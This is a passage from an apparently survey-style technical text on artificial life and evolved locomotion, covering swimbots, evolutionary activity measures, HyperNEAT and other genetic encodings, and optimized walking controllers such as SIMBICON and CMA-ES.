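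Ventrella expected the same preference to cause mass extinction in *GenePool*, but many populations thrived and split into two types. Most swimbots were "sitters", small and almost motionless, while a minority of "breeders" had whip-like tails and swam quickly from one sitter to the next. He saw similar results in several runs and suspected that a mutation in one or a few genes separates the types. These accounts include no success rates or measured speeds, so they show that swimming can decline under such a preference but not how often it does.

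### Whether such worlds have a goal

Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, Ventrella wanted a world in which nobody defines fitness arbitrarily. In his pond, and in PolyWorld after the start-up stage, no program ranks the creatures, and the value of a behaviour depends on what the other creatures do. For example, running along an edge helps a creature partly because earlier runners died there and left food.

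A sceptic could argue that the designer still sets a goal, but does so through the rules of the world instead of a fitness score. Ventrella placed food and mates where a motionless swimbot could not reach them, wrote the rule that makes a hungry swimbot pursue food, and chose how much energy each parent gives up. Yaeger set how much energy every action used. Changing the edges of PolyWorld seems to have changed how its creatures moved, much as a new fitness function might have.

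These worlds do favour movement by design. But a designer who rewards distance can be sure that selection will favour creatures that travel farther, by whatever means, and Ventrella could not be sure of that. His sitters reproduced successfully without swimming, which a distance score would have prevented.

Exploits are also harder to define without a score. The cannibals' free food was a fault only because Yaeger intended energy to have a source. He fixed it by changing the rules of the world, as other researchers did when creatures exploited errors in a physics simulator.

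### Measuring whether evolution continues

A world without a score needs another way to tell whether evolution is still producing anything useful. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, proposed measuring the rate at which useful genetic innovations enter a population. In a later version by Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, every genotype has a counter $a_i$ that increases by one for each time step the genotype exists. If $D$ is the number of genotypes alive, the mean activity is

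$$\bar{A}_{\text{cum}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_i a_i$$

Three genotypes that have lasted 100, 40 and 10 steps have a mean activity of 50. A second statistic, new activity, counts only genotypes that have recently lasted long enough to suggest they are well adapted.

A useless genotype can also survive by luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore run a "neutral shadow" alongside the real simulation. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths, but which creature reproduces or dies is random. They subtract the shadow's activity from that of the real population and attribute the remainder to adaptation. In one run of five million steps, a genotype had to last about 210,000 steps before its survival was better evidence of adaptation than of chance.

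Bedau and colleagues applied the statistics to Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. With mutation rates close to zero or one, Echo showed no more adaptation than its shadow. At intermediate rates, some settings produced a steady supply of successful new genotypes, but diversity stayed within limits. In the fossil record, by contrast, the number of families kept growing, and the group classed its evolutionary activity as unbounded. They suspected that no artificial world of the time could match this. A later world, Geb, passed the test, and its developer then looked for weaknesses in the test and identified two.

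The fossil comparison is imperfect because recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. The history of life also has no neutral shadow, so Bedau and colleagues treat a family's presence in the record as evidence that it was well adapted. The statistics depend on deciding in advance what to count, so they could miss a new kind of component. They also do not measure behaviour, and a pond could keep producing new genotypes whose creatures all swim in the same way.

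Bedau and colleagues do not identify what Echo lacks, but some limits follow from how such worlds work. The number of genotypes alive cannot exceed the number of creatures, and a fixed supply of energy or memory limits how many creatures can exist. The genetic code often sets another limit. A swimbot cannot grow an eleventh part, and Yaeger notes that his creatures could never evolve a sense of smell unless a programmer added one. Tierra, too, eventually stops producing anything new.

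### Larger worlds in 2025 and 2026

PolyWorld's larger runs had a little over 300 creatures. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of more than 60,000 on grids of up to about a million cells. Each creature has its own neural network and needs water, energy and biomass, a material it uses to build offspring. The creatures receive no reward, and their networks change only by mutation from parent to child.

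In landscapes with a clear direction from water to land, creatures with a compass evolved to make long trips inland to gather resources, and were much better at this than creatures without one. Their networks have no memory, so they cannot recall the way they came, but a compass and a sense of their own water supply could be enough to get them back to shore. Creatures with vision became better at foraging and attacking.

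These behaviours appeared more reliably in larger worlds, but Bejjani and colleagues increased the starting population in proportion to the area, so the comparison does not separate the effect of space from that of population size. As in PolyWorld, movement is built in. A creature turns or steps forward one cell.

In *Microcosmos*, Tensen, Regan and colleagues (2026) simulate elastic filaments that have to swim through a two-dimensional viscous fluid. In a very viscous fluid, a stroke that looks the same when played backwards produces no net movement, a result known as the scallop theorem. They tested the simulator with five hand-designed swimmers. At high viscosity, a swimmer that flapped a single joint made no progress, while one with hair-like cilia, which push out stiffly and curl up on the return stroke, kept moving.

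They then found a wide range of swimming gaits with quality-diversity search, which tries to find the best solution of each of many different kinds. This method still needs a measure of how good a solution is. Tensen and colleagues describe large-scale open-ended evolution as a long-term goal for their simulator.

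## Genetic encodings that grow bodies and gaits

A genetic encoding limits which designs can evolve and affects which of those a search is likely to reach. Ventrella's swimbots, for example, could have at most ten parts. With an indirect encoding like Sims's, an improvement to a leg has to evolve only once, and a small parameter count roughly indicates how much searching this saves.

Suppose ten numbers describe how a leg moves, and one of them sets how far the knee bends. A direct encoding stores these numbers separately for each of four legs, 40 in all. An indirect encoding could use 13, with ten describing the movement all four legs share and three setting the timing of the other legs relative to the first. Each child has one number changed at random, and for simplicity any change to a knee number is an improvement that selection keeps. With the indirect encoding, it takes 13 children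 on average to improve all four knees. With the direct encoding, the first knee takes an average of 10 children, the second about 13, the third 20 and the last 40, for a total of about 83.

The direct encoding may do even worse in practice. A robot with one improved leg and three old ones may turn in circles or stumble, and selection would then remove it.

The number of weights grows quickly with the size of the body. *Evolving Hebbian Neural Networks for Articulated Robot Locomotion* (Hahm, 2024) describes a simulated six-legged robot with 21 body segments, each with ten sensor neurons and three motor neurons. Connecting every sensor directly to every motor would take 13,230 weights.

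### Printed robots without a growth code

In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used a direct encoding to evolve robots that a 3D printer could make. Taylor and Massey describe these robots as bars and linear actuators (bars that change length) connected by ball-and-socket joints and controlled by a neural network. The genotype listed every bar, actuator and neuron separately. A run began with 200 empty machines and typically lasted 300 to 600 generations, during which mutations added, removed and altered parts. Fitness was the net distance a machine's centre of mass moved in a fixed time.

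The simulator was quasi-static. After each small change in an actuator's length, it found the machine's lowest-energy resting position and ignored momentum. Machines could crawl, push or drag themselves along but not jump or coast, so both the simulator and the score favoured slow gaits.

Lipson and Pollack printed three of the machines and fitted the motors by hand. One travelled about as far as its simulated version. The other two covered less than half the simulated distance, mainly because their limbs slipped on the floor. Researchers call this drop in performance from simulation to hardware the reality gap.

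Some of the evolved machines were symmetrical, although the encoding could not mirror a part and the score did not measure symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggested that a symmetrical machine is more likely to move in a straight line, which increases its net distance. Selection can therefore produce a symmetrical body without an indirect encoding, but both halves have to evolve separately, which is easier for a machine with few parts.

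### Rewriting grammars

Gregory Hornby and Pollack next evolved creatures with L-systems, grammars that the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer devised to describe plant growth. An L-system starts with a short string and, in each round, simultaneously replaces every symbol that has a rule. After a set number of rounds, the program reads the string from left to right as building instructions.

In a small invented grammar, `T` builds a trunk block and `s` builds a leg segment. The signs `+` and `-` turn left and right, and brackets enclose a side branch, after which building continues from the trunk. The symbols `A` and `L` build nothing themselves, but each has a rule:

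- `A` becomes `T(+L)(-L)A`
- `L` becomes `ss`

| Round | String | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `A` | Nothing |
| 1 | `T(+L)(-L)A` | One trunk block |
| 2 | `T(+ss)(-ss)T(+L)(-L)A` | Two trunk blocks, two legs |
| 3 | `T(+ss)(-ss)T(+ss)(-ss)T(+L)(-L)A` | Three trunk blocks, four legs |

The third round gives a four-legged body of eleven parts. The last trunk block has no legs yet because its two `L` symbols have not turned into segments. A fourth round would give a six-legged body of sixteen parts from the same two rules. A mutation that changes the second rule to `sss` adds a segment to every leg, and one that deletes `(-L)` from the first rule removes all the legs on the right.

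Sims's directed graphs reuse parts in a similar way. Hornby and Pollack's grammars generated both the bodies and the controllers of creatures with hundreds of parts. The grammar rules could also take numerical parameters, so successive copies of a part could differ in length or angle.

### Growth from a single cell

Josh Bongard and Rolf Pfeifer simulated a process closer to the development of an embryo. A creature began as a single sphere with a full set of genes. Active genes released simulated chemicals that spread through the body and switched other genes on or off. Some chemicals made a sphere grow, and a sphere that grew large enough split into two connected ones. Other chemicals changed the neural network developing inside the body. Once growth stopped, the program tested the creature.

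In this kind of system, cells with identical genes can develop differently because they contain different amounts of each chemical. For example, the first sphere in a row of four might release a chemical whose concentration halves from one sphere to the next, giving concentrations of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If a gene starts a limb wherever the concentration is below 0.3, limbs grow on the third and fourth spheres. If a mutation raises the threshold to 0.6, the second sphere grows one too. The new limb has everything the genes already specify for a limb.

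Frédéric Gruau's Cellular Encoding, which Hahm reimplemented, grows only the neural network. The genotype is a sequence of trees of instructions that develop a single ancestor cell into a network, and one group of instructions can serve several legs. For a six-legged walker, Gruau designed the modules of the initial genotype by hand, one each for a foot, a leg and half of the body, so the search did not have to discover that the legs were alike. A later variant by Jérôme Kodjabachian and Jean-Arcady Meyer placed the cells on a plane, where they could move and grow connections towards each other.

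### CPPNs and HyperNEAT

Simulating growth takes computing time, and evolution has to find a chemical pattern before cells can use it to tell front from back. In *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*, Stanley proposed compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which skip growth. A CPPN is a function that takes a position and returns the property of whatever is there. Stanley (2007) argues that local interactions between growing cells may be less essential to natural encoding than researchers usually assume.

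A CPPN is a network of simple functions, and mutation can change the connections or add functions. A Gaussian, or bell curve, produces symmetry because it is the same on both sides of its peak. A sine wave produces repetition, and feeding it into a Gaussian gives a row of symmetrical motifs. A CPPN that gives a colour for every point produces a picture. *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) used a CPPN to choose the materials of soft bodies.

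In HyperNEAT, the CPPN sets the connection weights of a neural network. The experimenter places each neuron at a point in a grid. For every possible connection, the program enters the coordinates of the two neurons and reads off the weight:

$$w = \text{CPPN}(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$$

Suppose the sensors and motors of four legs lie in rows 1 to 4, and the CPPN has evolved the function

$$w = a\,e^{-(y_1 - y_2)^2 / b}$$

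With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the weight is 3 between a sensor and a motor of the same leg, 1.1 between neighbouring rows and almost zero between rows further apart. These two numbers set all 16 weights between the rows. A mutation that makes $a$ negative reverses every leg's response to its own sensors. If the CPPN gains another function that changes sign between rows 3 and 4, the fourth leg can do the opposite of the other three.

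HyperNEAT evolves its CPPNs with a method called NEAT, which starts with small networks and adds nodes and links by mutation. NEAT also temporarily protects new designs from competition with older ones that have had more time to improve.

### The HyperNEAT quadruped

*On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) compared HyperNEAT with two direct encodings on a simulated four-legged robot. All three methods used the same body, simulated world and fitness function, so this is one of the few experiments that vary only part of the search.

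The robot had a flat torso and three hinges in each leg. Its controller received the joint angles, a touch signal from each foot, the tilt and heading of the torso, and a sine wave with a period of about 0.75 seconds. It output a desired angle for each of the 12 joints. The HyperNEAT controller had three layers of 20 neurons with 800 connections, and each leg had its own row in the grid.

A trial lasted six seconds. It ended early if any part other than a lower leg touched the ground, or if the joints changed direction more than 960 times. The second rule reflected the limits of real motors, and it also ruled out very fast twitching of the kind that Sims's early swimmers exploited. If $d$ is the greatest distance the robot reached, its fitness was

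$$\text{fitness} = 2^{d^2}$$

A robot that reaches 2 units scores 16, and one that reaches 2.2 units scores about 29. A 10% gain in distance therefore raises fitness by almost 80%, which helps selection act on small improvements.

The first direct encoding, FT-NEAT, evolved each of the 800 weights separately and otherwise matched HyperNEAT as closely as possible. The second, ordinary NEAT, could also add hidden neurons. Each method had 50 runs, each with 150 robots and 1,000 generations.

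HyperNEAT's robots travelled significantly farther than those evolved with either direct encoding. The best gait from each of its 50 runs was regular. In 36 runs, the robot bounded with all four legs moving together. In nine, three legs moved together and the fourth moved in the opposite phase, somewhat like a gallop. In four, the left legs alternated with the right ones. A few of the direct encodings' best robots also had coordinated gaits, but in most of the others, some legs flailed, tripped the robot or pushed against each other.

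All three methods had the same sine wave as an input, so a rhythmic input alone was not enough to coordinate the legs. The fitness function did not reward regularity. Clune and colleagues attribute the regular gaits to the encoding and to the fact that such gaits happen to be fast in this body. Some random HyperNEAT controllers in the first generation already moved their legs in a coordinated way, before any selection.

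When Clune and colleagues removed the six-second limit, only HyperNEAT's gaits kept the robot upright for more than six seconds on average. A robot that repeats the same movement every cycle is likely to complete another cycle, whereas an irregular sequence of movements can work for six seconds and then fail.

Some of the best genotypes had only 26 links, about one for every 31 connections in the controller. Mutations to such a compact code have large effects. Among offspring produced by mutation alone, 5.8% of HyperNEAT's were more than 20 times as fit as their parents, compared with 0.35% for FT-NEAT and 0.21% for NEAT. On this fitness scale, a robot that increases its distance from 1 unit to 2.3 becomes about 20 times as fit. HyperNEAT also produced more offspring that were much worse than their parents, but selection removes these and keeps the rare large gains. Another group had earlier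 found that mutations to an L-system were more often beneficial than mutations to a direct encoding.

### Knowledge hidden in the layout

The regularity of the gaits HyperNEAT produces depends partly on where the experimenter places the neurons. Clune and colleagues tried four orders for the rows that represent the legs. Most robots bounded on all four legs whatever the order. But all four gaits that paired the left legs against the right legs appeared when the two left legs had neighbouring rows. All seven that paired the front legs against the back legs appeared when the two front legs had neighbouring rows. HyperNEAT can produce a pattern that divides the grid once more easily than one that groups separated rows.

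In 23 of the 25 gaits with one leg out of phase, that leg was in the last row. A function needs to change sign only once to separate an end row from the others, but twice to separate a middle row. This does not explain why the odd leg was so rarely in the first row, which Clune and colleagues suspect is due to the functions available to the CPPN.

In an earlier experiment, randomly scrambling the neurons' positions made HyperNEAT perform significantly worse. Its advantage therefore depends partly on a layout that reflects the robot's body, which the designer supplies separately from the fitness function. The direct encodings cannot use this layout because they treat each weight separately.

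HyperNEAT is also worse at dividing a network into modules, groups of neurons with many connections to each other and few to the rest. Clune (2010), in *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks with Generative Encodings Inspired by Developmental Biology*, found that it produced a modular network on a simple problem but not on harder ones where modules would have helped.

### When the legs are not alike

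Clune and colleagues made the walking problem less regular by making some joints faulty. Each faulty joint added its own error, of up to 2.5 degrees in either direction, to every angle the controller specified. The error stayed the same throughout a run. The more faulty joints a robot had, the less its legs behaved alike.

They also tested a hybrid called HybrID. It begins with HyperNEAT and later turns the resulting controller into a list of separate weights, which FT-NEAT continues to evolve.

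| Faulty joints (of 12) | HyperNEAT against the direct encodings | Gain of HybrID over HyperNEAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Significantly better than both | 5% |
| 1 | Significantly better than both | 10% |
| 4 | No significant lead over both | 27% |
| 8 | Worse than both, significantly so for FT-NEAT | 64% |
| 12 | Worse than both, significantly so for NEAT | 44% |

HybrID's gains are statistically significant from four faulty joints upwards. It also beat both direct encodings at every level.

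The direct encodings also did worse as the number of faulty joints increased, though their performance fell less sharply than HyperNEAT's. This is surprising because they have no mechanism for reusing information. Clune and colleagues suggest that the limits on the weights are partly responsible. Mutations that would push a weight beyond 3 or −3 set it to the limit instead, so many weights end up with the same extreme value, and joints with the same weights move alike. A faulty joint needs a different weight to match the others, and that weight may be outside the limits or harder to reach.

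HyperNEAT struggled with exceptions in a simpler test. Clune and colleagues used it to try to reproduce a list of 81 weights, about 90% of which had the same value while the rest were random. Within a few generations, HyperNEAT had set every weight to the common value, but it then failed to correct the remaining weights for hundreds of generations. A CPPN can make exceptions for a region of the grid, such as a whole row, but changing one weight without affecting its neighbours takes a much more complicated function.

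The faulty robots walked better once HybrID let evolution change individual weights, which suggests that difficulty of control was probably not the only reason HyperNEAT did worse on them. In many of these runs, the direct-encoding stage noticeably changed only a few weights and left the overall pattern in place. In one run, the only visible change was a single strong connection.

A practical drawback of the original hybrid is that the experimenter must decide when to switch. Helms and Clune tested two alternatives in *Improving HybrID*. One switches automatically when fitness stops improving. The other evolves a CPPN and a list of individual corrections at the same time and adds them together, so it needs no switch. Each did better than the original on some types of problem. Clune and colleagues suggest that learning during a robot's lifetime could also supply the corrections, but they did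 not test this.

### HyperNEAT on a physical robot

A physical robot's joints are never exactly alike, so the robot is a natural test for an encoding that favours regularity. In 2011, Jason Yosinski and colleagues evolved gaits directly on QuadraTot, an open-source, 3D-printed, four-legged robot. They compared HyperNEAT with several methods that adjust the parameters of a ready-made periodic movement. HyperNEAT produced the fastest gaits, up to nearly nine times as fast as a hand-designed gait for the robot.

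The hand-designed gait was slow, however, and *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding*, by Lee, Yosinski and colleagues, describes HyperNEAT's results on the hardware as unimpressive. A simpler encoding, hand-tuned to give regular gaits, later produced faster ones on the same robot. But those gaits had first evolved in simulation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the encoding from the effect of the number of trials. A single run with the simulated quadruped allowed 150,000 trials of up to six seconds each, which could take more than ten days of continuous walking on a physical robot, not counting repairs.

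Lee and colleagues therefore evolved HyperNEAT's gaits in simulation as well and transferred them to QuadraTot. These were the fastest gaits reported for the robot up to then. The encoding's advantage carried over to hardware, but only after a simulator provided enough trials.

Shen, Yosinski and colleagues continued to test learning methods entirely on QuadraTot because many robots have no accurate simulator. For those robots, a small set of parameters that already describes a regular gait may be more practical than a flexible encoding.

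### Direct bodies with shared controllers in 2026

Recent work on evolved robots often combines a direct encoding of the body with a controller that reuses its parameters. In *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots*, de Bruin, Glette and colleagues (2026) encode each two-dimensional robot as a grid of 25 squares, each empty or filled with one of four materials. They chose this simple encoding over indirect and grammar-based ones to keep the focus on learning, and note that earlier work had found it effective. A mutation changes one to three squares.

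Their controller is a neural network with 321 parameters, and every square of the body runs an identical copy. Separate networks for 25 squares would need 8,025 parameters. The copies can still act differently because each receives signals from its own surroundings, much as the leg circuits of Sims's creatures did.

A shared network also fits any body, so a robot can start from controllers that other robots have already learned. De Bruin and colleagues found that robots that did this clearly outperformed robots that learned alone with the same amount of computation. Learning from several robots tended to improve performance more consistently than learning from one, but no single way of choosing those robots was best.

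An ordinary neural network is harder to pass on to offspring because its fixed set of inputs and outputs no longer matches the body when a mutation adds or removes a part. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a graph network, which treats the body as a set of connected points and applies the same weights to each. When the body mutates, the child inherits these shared weights and the outputs for the actuators it still has, and only new actuators start with random weights.

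On a box-throwing task, the best robots with graph networks scored 6.08 and 6.26 in two versions of the method. With ordinary networks, the best robot scored 3.27 when children inherited their parent's controller and 3.35 when they learned from scratch, so inheritance did not help there. These four scores come from runs with the same random seed, and each task's average comes from only three runs. The four tasks involved pushing, throwing, carrying and catching, so the results may not hold for locomotion. The evolved bodies were broadly similar whichever controller the robots had.

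## Optimized controllers in computer animation before deep learning

Animators also needed controllers for simulated bodies, but they wanted more say over the result than Sims had. An animator usually has a particular character in mind, which should walk in a particular style and may have to respond to a player during the simulation.

In an established technique called spacetime constraints, the animator specifies what a figure should do, such as reach a point by a certain time. The technique then refines a trial motion until it obeys the laws of physics and uses little effort. Wang (2010) explains in *Locomotion Synthesis Methods for Humanoid Characters* that forces found this way generally stop working if anything in the surroundings changes. A controller reads its sensors during the motion, so it has a chance of recovering from a push.

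### Random networks and stimulus-response rules

*Sensor-Actuator Networks* (van de Panne and Fiume, 1993) describes small networks that control two-dimensional figures made of rigid links. The user designs the figure and places its sensors, which are either on or off. A sensor might turn on when a foot touches the ground or when a joint is within a certain range of angles. Each node in the network adds up its weighted inputs and turns on if the sum is positive, after a delay of roughly a tenth of a second. The last nodes set desired joint angles for springs like those in Reil and Husbands' later biped.

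The "bounder", a figure with five links, has 240 weights in its network. Each weight is a whole number from −2 to 2, so there are $5^{240}$ possible controllers. Van de Panne and Fiume searched this space by choosing all the weights at random, running the figure for six seconds and measuring how far it moved in either direction. Typically, 1 to 5% of random networks moved the figure usefully. At a rate of 1%, a batch of 200 networks has an 87% chance of including at least one useful controller. Batches of this size produced useful controllers for all ten of their creatures, and most batches took one to six hours on a workstation.

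A second stage made about 1,000 small trial changes to a promising controller. It adjusted the sensor ranges, joint limits, springs and delays but not the weights, because a small change to a weight usually had either no effect or a very large one. This stage made the gaits faster but less able to cope with rough ground.

The simplest figures moved in the most unusual ways. The "cart" had two links and one joint, and a run of 1,000 random networks produced five gaits for it, including the cartwheels van de Panne and Fiume had hoped for. The bounder hopped and shuffled, and a six-link walker shuffled, hopped or took alternating steps. For many figures, the gait depended on how slippery the ground was.

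The random stage had no inheritance or selection between generations, so finding a gait for simple bodies like these did not require evolution. The gaits depended heavily on the design of the network. When van de Panne and Fiume removed the delays and made the nodes respond more smoothly, most creatures moved briefly and then came to rest. Fewer of the motions looked good for more complicated bodies, with six or more links, and van de Panne and Fiume considered it futile to search for a human high jump this way.

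Ngo and Marks, in *Spacetime constraints revisited* (1993), searched for sets of stimulus-response rules instead of network weights. A made-up example of such a rule is "if the front foot is on the ground and the body is sinking, straighten the rear joint". The state of the figure and its surroundings determines which rule is active at each moment. A genetic algorithm running on a parallel computer chose the rules' parameters and scored the resulting motion. Earlier spacetime constraints methods could only refine a motion that someone supplied, whereas this search could find several new motions for the same request from scratch.

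In 1995, Radek Grzeszczuk and Demetri Terzopoulos optimized controllers for simulated marine animals, whose bodies had many more moving parts. Wang points out that swimming has an advantage for this kind of search because it involves no footfalls. A small change to a swimmer's stroke usually changes its score only slightly, whereas a small change to a walker's step can make it trip, which suddenly lowers its score.

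### SIMBICON's poses and balance rule

In *SIMBICON* (2007), Yin, Loken and van de Panne wrote that controllers found by searching had not yet proved robust enough for general use in animation. Their own biped controller used no fitness function, and its structure was simple enough for a person to adjust with sliders while watching the simulation.

SIMBICON moves a figure through a short cycle of target poses. A walk has four poses, two for each step. The table gives the main target angles for the three-dimensional walk. The "swing" leg is in the air, and the "stance" leg supports the body.

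| Part of the step | Ends | Swing hip | Swing knee | Stance knee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the foot | After 0.3 seconds | 0.5 rad (29° forward) | 63° bent | 3° bent |
| Put it down | When the foot touches the ground | −0.1 rad (6° back) | 3° bent | 6° bent |

The joints rarely reach these angles. In the second half of the step, the target behind the body makes the leg swing back and down until the foot meets the ground, which starts the next step.

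A figure that only followed these poses would soon fall over. SIMBICON therefore measures the angles of the torso and the swing hip against the vertical instead of against the neighbouring body part, so a leaning torso does not change where the foot goes. It also adjusts the target angle of the swing hip continuously:

$$\theta_d = \theta_{d0} + c_d\,d + c_v\,v$$

Here $\theta_{d0}$ is the angle from the pose, $d$ is the horizontal distance from the stance ankle to the centre of mass, and $v$ is the velocity of the centre of mass. The constants $c_d$ and $c_v$ set how strongly the leg responds to $d$ and $v$, and are 0.5 and 0.2 for the three-dimensional walk.

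Suppose the foot is coming down while the centre of mass is 0.20 m ahead of the stance ankle and moving at 1.0 m/s. The target angle is $-0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.20$ radians. If a push from behind raises the distance to 0.25 m and the speed to 1.5 m/s, the target becomes $-0.1 + 0.125 + 0.30 = 0.325$ radians. A straight 0.9 m leg at this angle would put the foot about 11 cm further forward. The body then slows down because it has to rise over a foot that is further ahead. In three dimensions, SIMBICON applies the same rule sideways.

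The constants do not have to be exact. With the other settings unchanged, the walk stayed stable for forward values of $c_v$ from 0.03 to 0.59. Below that range the figure gained speed until it fell, and above it the figure usually rocked back and forth more and more.

With this rule, the two-dimensional walker withstood 600-newton forward pushes lasting a tenth of a second at all ten points in the stride that Yin and colleagues tested. Each push added about 0.67 m/s to the 90 kg figure's speed. The walker also coped with unexpected downward steps of 20 cm. A skipping gait could withstand forward pushes of only 40 newtons. The three-dimensional figure could trip on stairs because it could not detect them in advance.

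Yin and colleagues designed 12 repeating gaits for the two-dimensional body, including a crouched walk, a backward walk, a run and a "scissor hop". All 12 used the same body and balance rule, so their differences in style came from the poses and timing that a person chose. *Biped Controller for Character Animation*, by Yin, Coros and van de Panne, describes a successor called GENBICON, which uses an inverted pendulum, a simple model of a body balanced on one leg, to help place the foot. In the most basic version of that model, a body moving at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground comes to rest over a foot placed about 0.30 m ahead.

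### How CMA-ES tunes a controller

Wang calls SIMBICON remarkably robust but describes its gait as a march. SIMBICON gets most of its forward push from the hip, whereas people rely heavily on the ankle and let the knee swing almost freely. Wang, Fleet and Hertzmann (2009, *Optimizing Walking Controllers*) kept this kind of hand-built controller but used a program to set its parameters, in order to produce a more human walk.

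Their search method was CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It describes a cloud of possible settings by a mean $m$, which is the centre of the cloud, and a covariance matrix $C$, which records how widely each parameter varies and which parameters vary together. One generation has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The program draws a set of candidates at random from the cloud.
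2. **Rank.** It simulates each candidate and sorts them by score.
3. **Move the mean.** It moves the centre of the cloud to a weighted average of the best candidates.
4. **Reshape the covariance.** It stretches the cloud in the directions where those candidates lay.

If $x_i$ is the $i$-th best candidate, the last two steps in simplified form are

$$m' = \sum_i w_i\,x_i, \qquad C' = (1-c)\,C + c\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - m)(x_i - m)^\top$$

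The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $c$ sets how quickly the cloud changes shape. The full method also adjusts the overall size of the cloud and uses the path of the mean over earlier generations.

In an invented example, a walker has two parameters, a hip angle with a mean of 0.40 radians and a lift time with a mean of 0.30 seconds.

| Candidate | Hip angle (rad) | Lift time (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
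| A | 0.50 | 0.34 | 5.1 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.32 | 4.6 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.33 | 4.2 |
| D | 0.38 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.8 |
| F | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.3 |

If the program gives A, B and C equal weight, the new mean is 0.46 radians and 0.33 seconds. All three are above the old mean on both parameters, so the cloud also stretches diagonally, and more of the next candidates will combine a larger swing with a longer lift. A search that changed one number at a time might reject both changes, because a leg that swings further without a longer lift could land badly.

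CMA-ES needs only the ranking of the candidates' scores. Many other optimization methods follow the gradient, the direction in which the score improves fastest, but collisions and joint limits make a walker's score change abruptly. Wang notes that estimating a gradient from trial runs would also take at least one simulation per parameter at each step of the search. A small cluster of computers can also simulate the CMA-ES candidates in parallel.

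The covariance matrix limits how many parameters the method can handle. The matrix has 1,275 separate entries for 50 parameters, but it would have more than three billion for the 79,372 weights of the plain network in Bhattasali and colleagues' quadruped. Evolution strategies for large neural networks usually omit the full matrix.

### Scores that favour a human walk

The 2009 score included penalties for joint power, angular momentum and head movement, among other terms. Joint power is torque multiplied by speed of rotation. A knee that turns at 4 radians per second under a torque of 30 newton-metres uses 120 watts, while one that swings freely at the same speed uses none. The power penalty therefore favours a lower leg that swings like a pendulum. The other two penalties discourage gaits that twist the body or shake the head.

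The optimized walkers pushed off with their toes, let the knee swing almost passively and straightened the leg before it landed. Wang and colleagues did not write these features into the score, although they chose its terms based on biomechanics. They also examined how each term affected the style, and optimized walks for different speeds, slopes and body shapes. According to Wang's thesis, the search could start from a rough, unstable controller set by hand, so the final style did not simply come from a good starting gait.

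Those walkers trained in a world where every trial was the same. In *Optimizing Walking Controllers for Uncertain Inputs and Environments*, Wang, Fleet and Hertzmann (2010) added random disturbances, such as gusts of wind and errors in the joint torques. They then optimized the average score over many possible disturbances, estimated from a sample of $N$ simulations:

$$J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R(\theta, \xi_k)$$

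where $\theta$ is the set of controller parameters, $\xi_k$ is one random series of disturbances and $R$ is the score for that simulation. Suppose a relaxed walk scores 10 when it stays upright but falls and scores 0 in four windy trials out of ten, while a cautious walk always scores 8. In still air the relaxed walk wins. In the wind it averages 6, and the cautious one wins.

In still surroundings, the optimized figure had a relaxed walk. In gusty wind, it walked more aggressively, with its feet further apart. On a slippery surface with errors in its joint torques, it walked cautiously and held its arms out. On a narrow wall on a windy day, it took small steps with its feet close together. When it carried hot drinks, it walked slowly and kept its arms steady. The wall and hot-drink examples also added requirements to the task, but the gusty wind and slippery surface examples show how strongly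 the world alone can affect a gait. Wang and colleagues did not have to script a separate style for either.

### Muscles in place of motors

These walkers had an idealized motor at each joint to supply torque. Such motors can produce combinations of torques that human muscles could not, or that would take a person a lot of energy. In 2012, Jack Wang and other colleagues replaced some of the motors with simulated muscles in *Optimizing Locomotion Controllers Using Biologically-Based Actuators and Objectives*. Eight muscles in each leg drove the forward and backward movement of the hip, knee and ankle.

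The muscles follow the Hill model, which *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation*, a 2021 review, describes as an active part with springs beside it and in series with it. The springs stand for passive tissue and the tendon. The force of the muscle, leaving out the tendon, is roughly

$$F = F_{\max}\,\bigl[\,a\,f_L(l)\,f_V(\dot l) + f_P(l)\,\bigr]$$

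Here $a$ is the activation, from 0 to 1, and $f_L$ and $f_V$ describe how the active force depends on the muscle's length and shortening speed. The last term is the passive force of a stretched muscle. If a muscle with a maximum force of 1,000 newtons is half activated, at a length that allows 80% of its force and a shortening speed that allows 50%, its active force is 200 newtons.

The 2012 optimization minimized metabolic energy while satisfying terms for the walking or running task. Metabolic energy differs from mechanical power because a muscle holding a knee bent uses metabolic energy even though the joint does no mechanical work. Minimizing it therefore also discourages standing or walking in a crouch. The muscles and the energy term together made the gaits measurably more realistic.

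A designer can copy the muscles of a human leg from anatomy, but has no such guide for an invented creature. In *Flexible Muscle-Based Locomotion for Bipedal Creatures*, Geijtenbeek, van de Panne and van der Stappen (2013) optimized the routes of the muscles over the bones along with the controller. The route determines a muscle's leverage. A muscle that pulls with 1,000 newtons at 3 cm from the centre of a joint produces 30 newton-metres of torque, and at 5 cm it produces 50. But at 5 cm it has to shorten two-thirds faster to turn the joint at the same speed, and a muscle pulls with less force when it shortens faster, so the best route depends on the movement.

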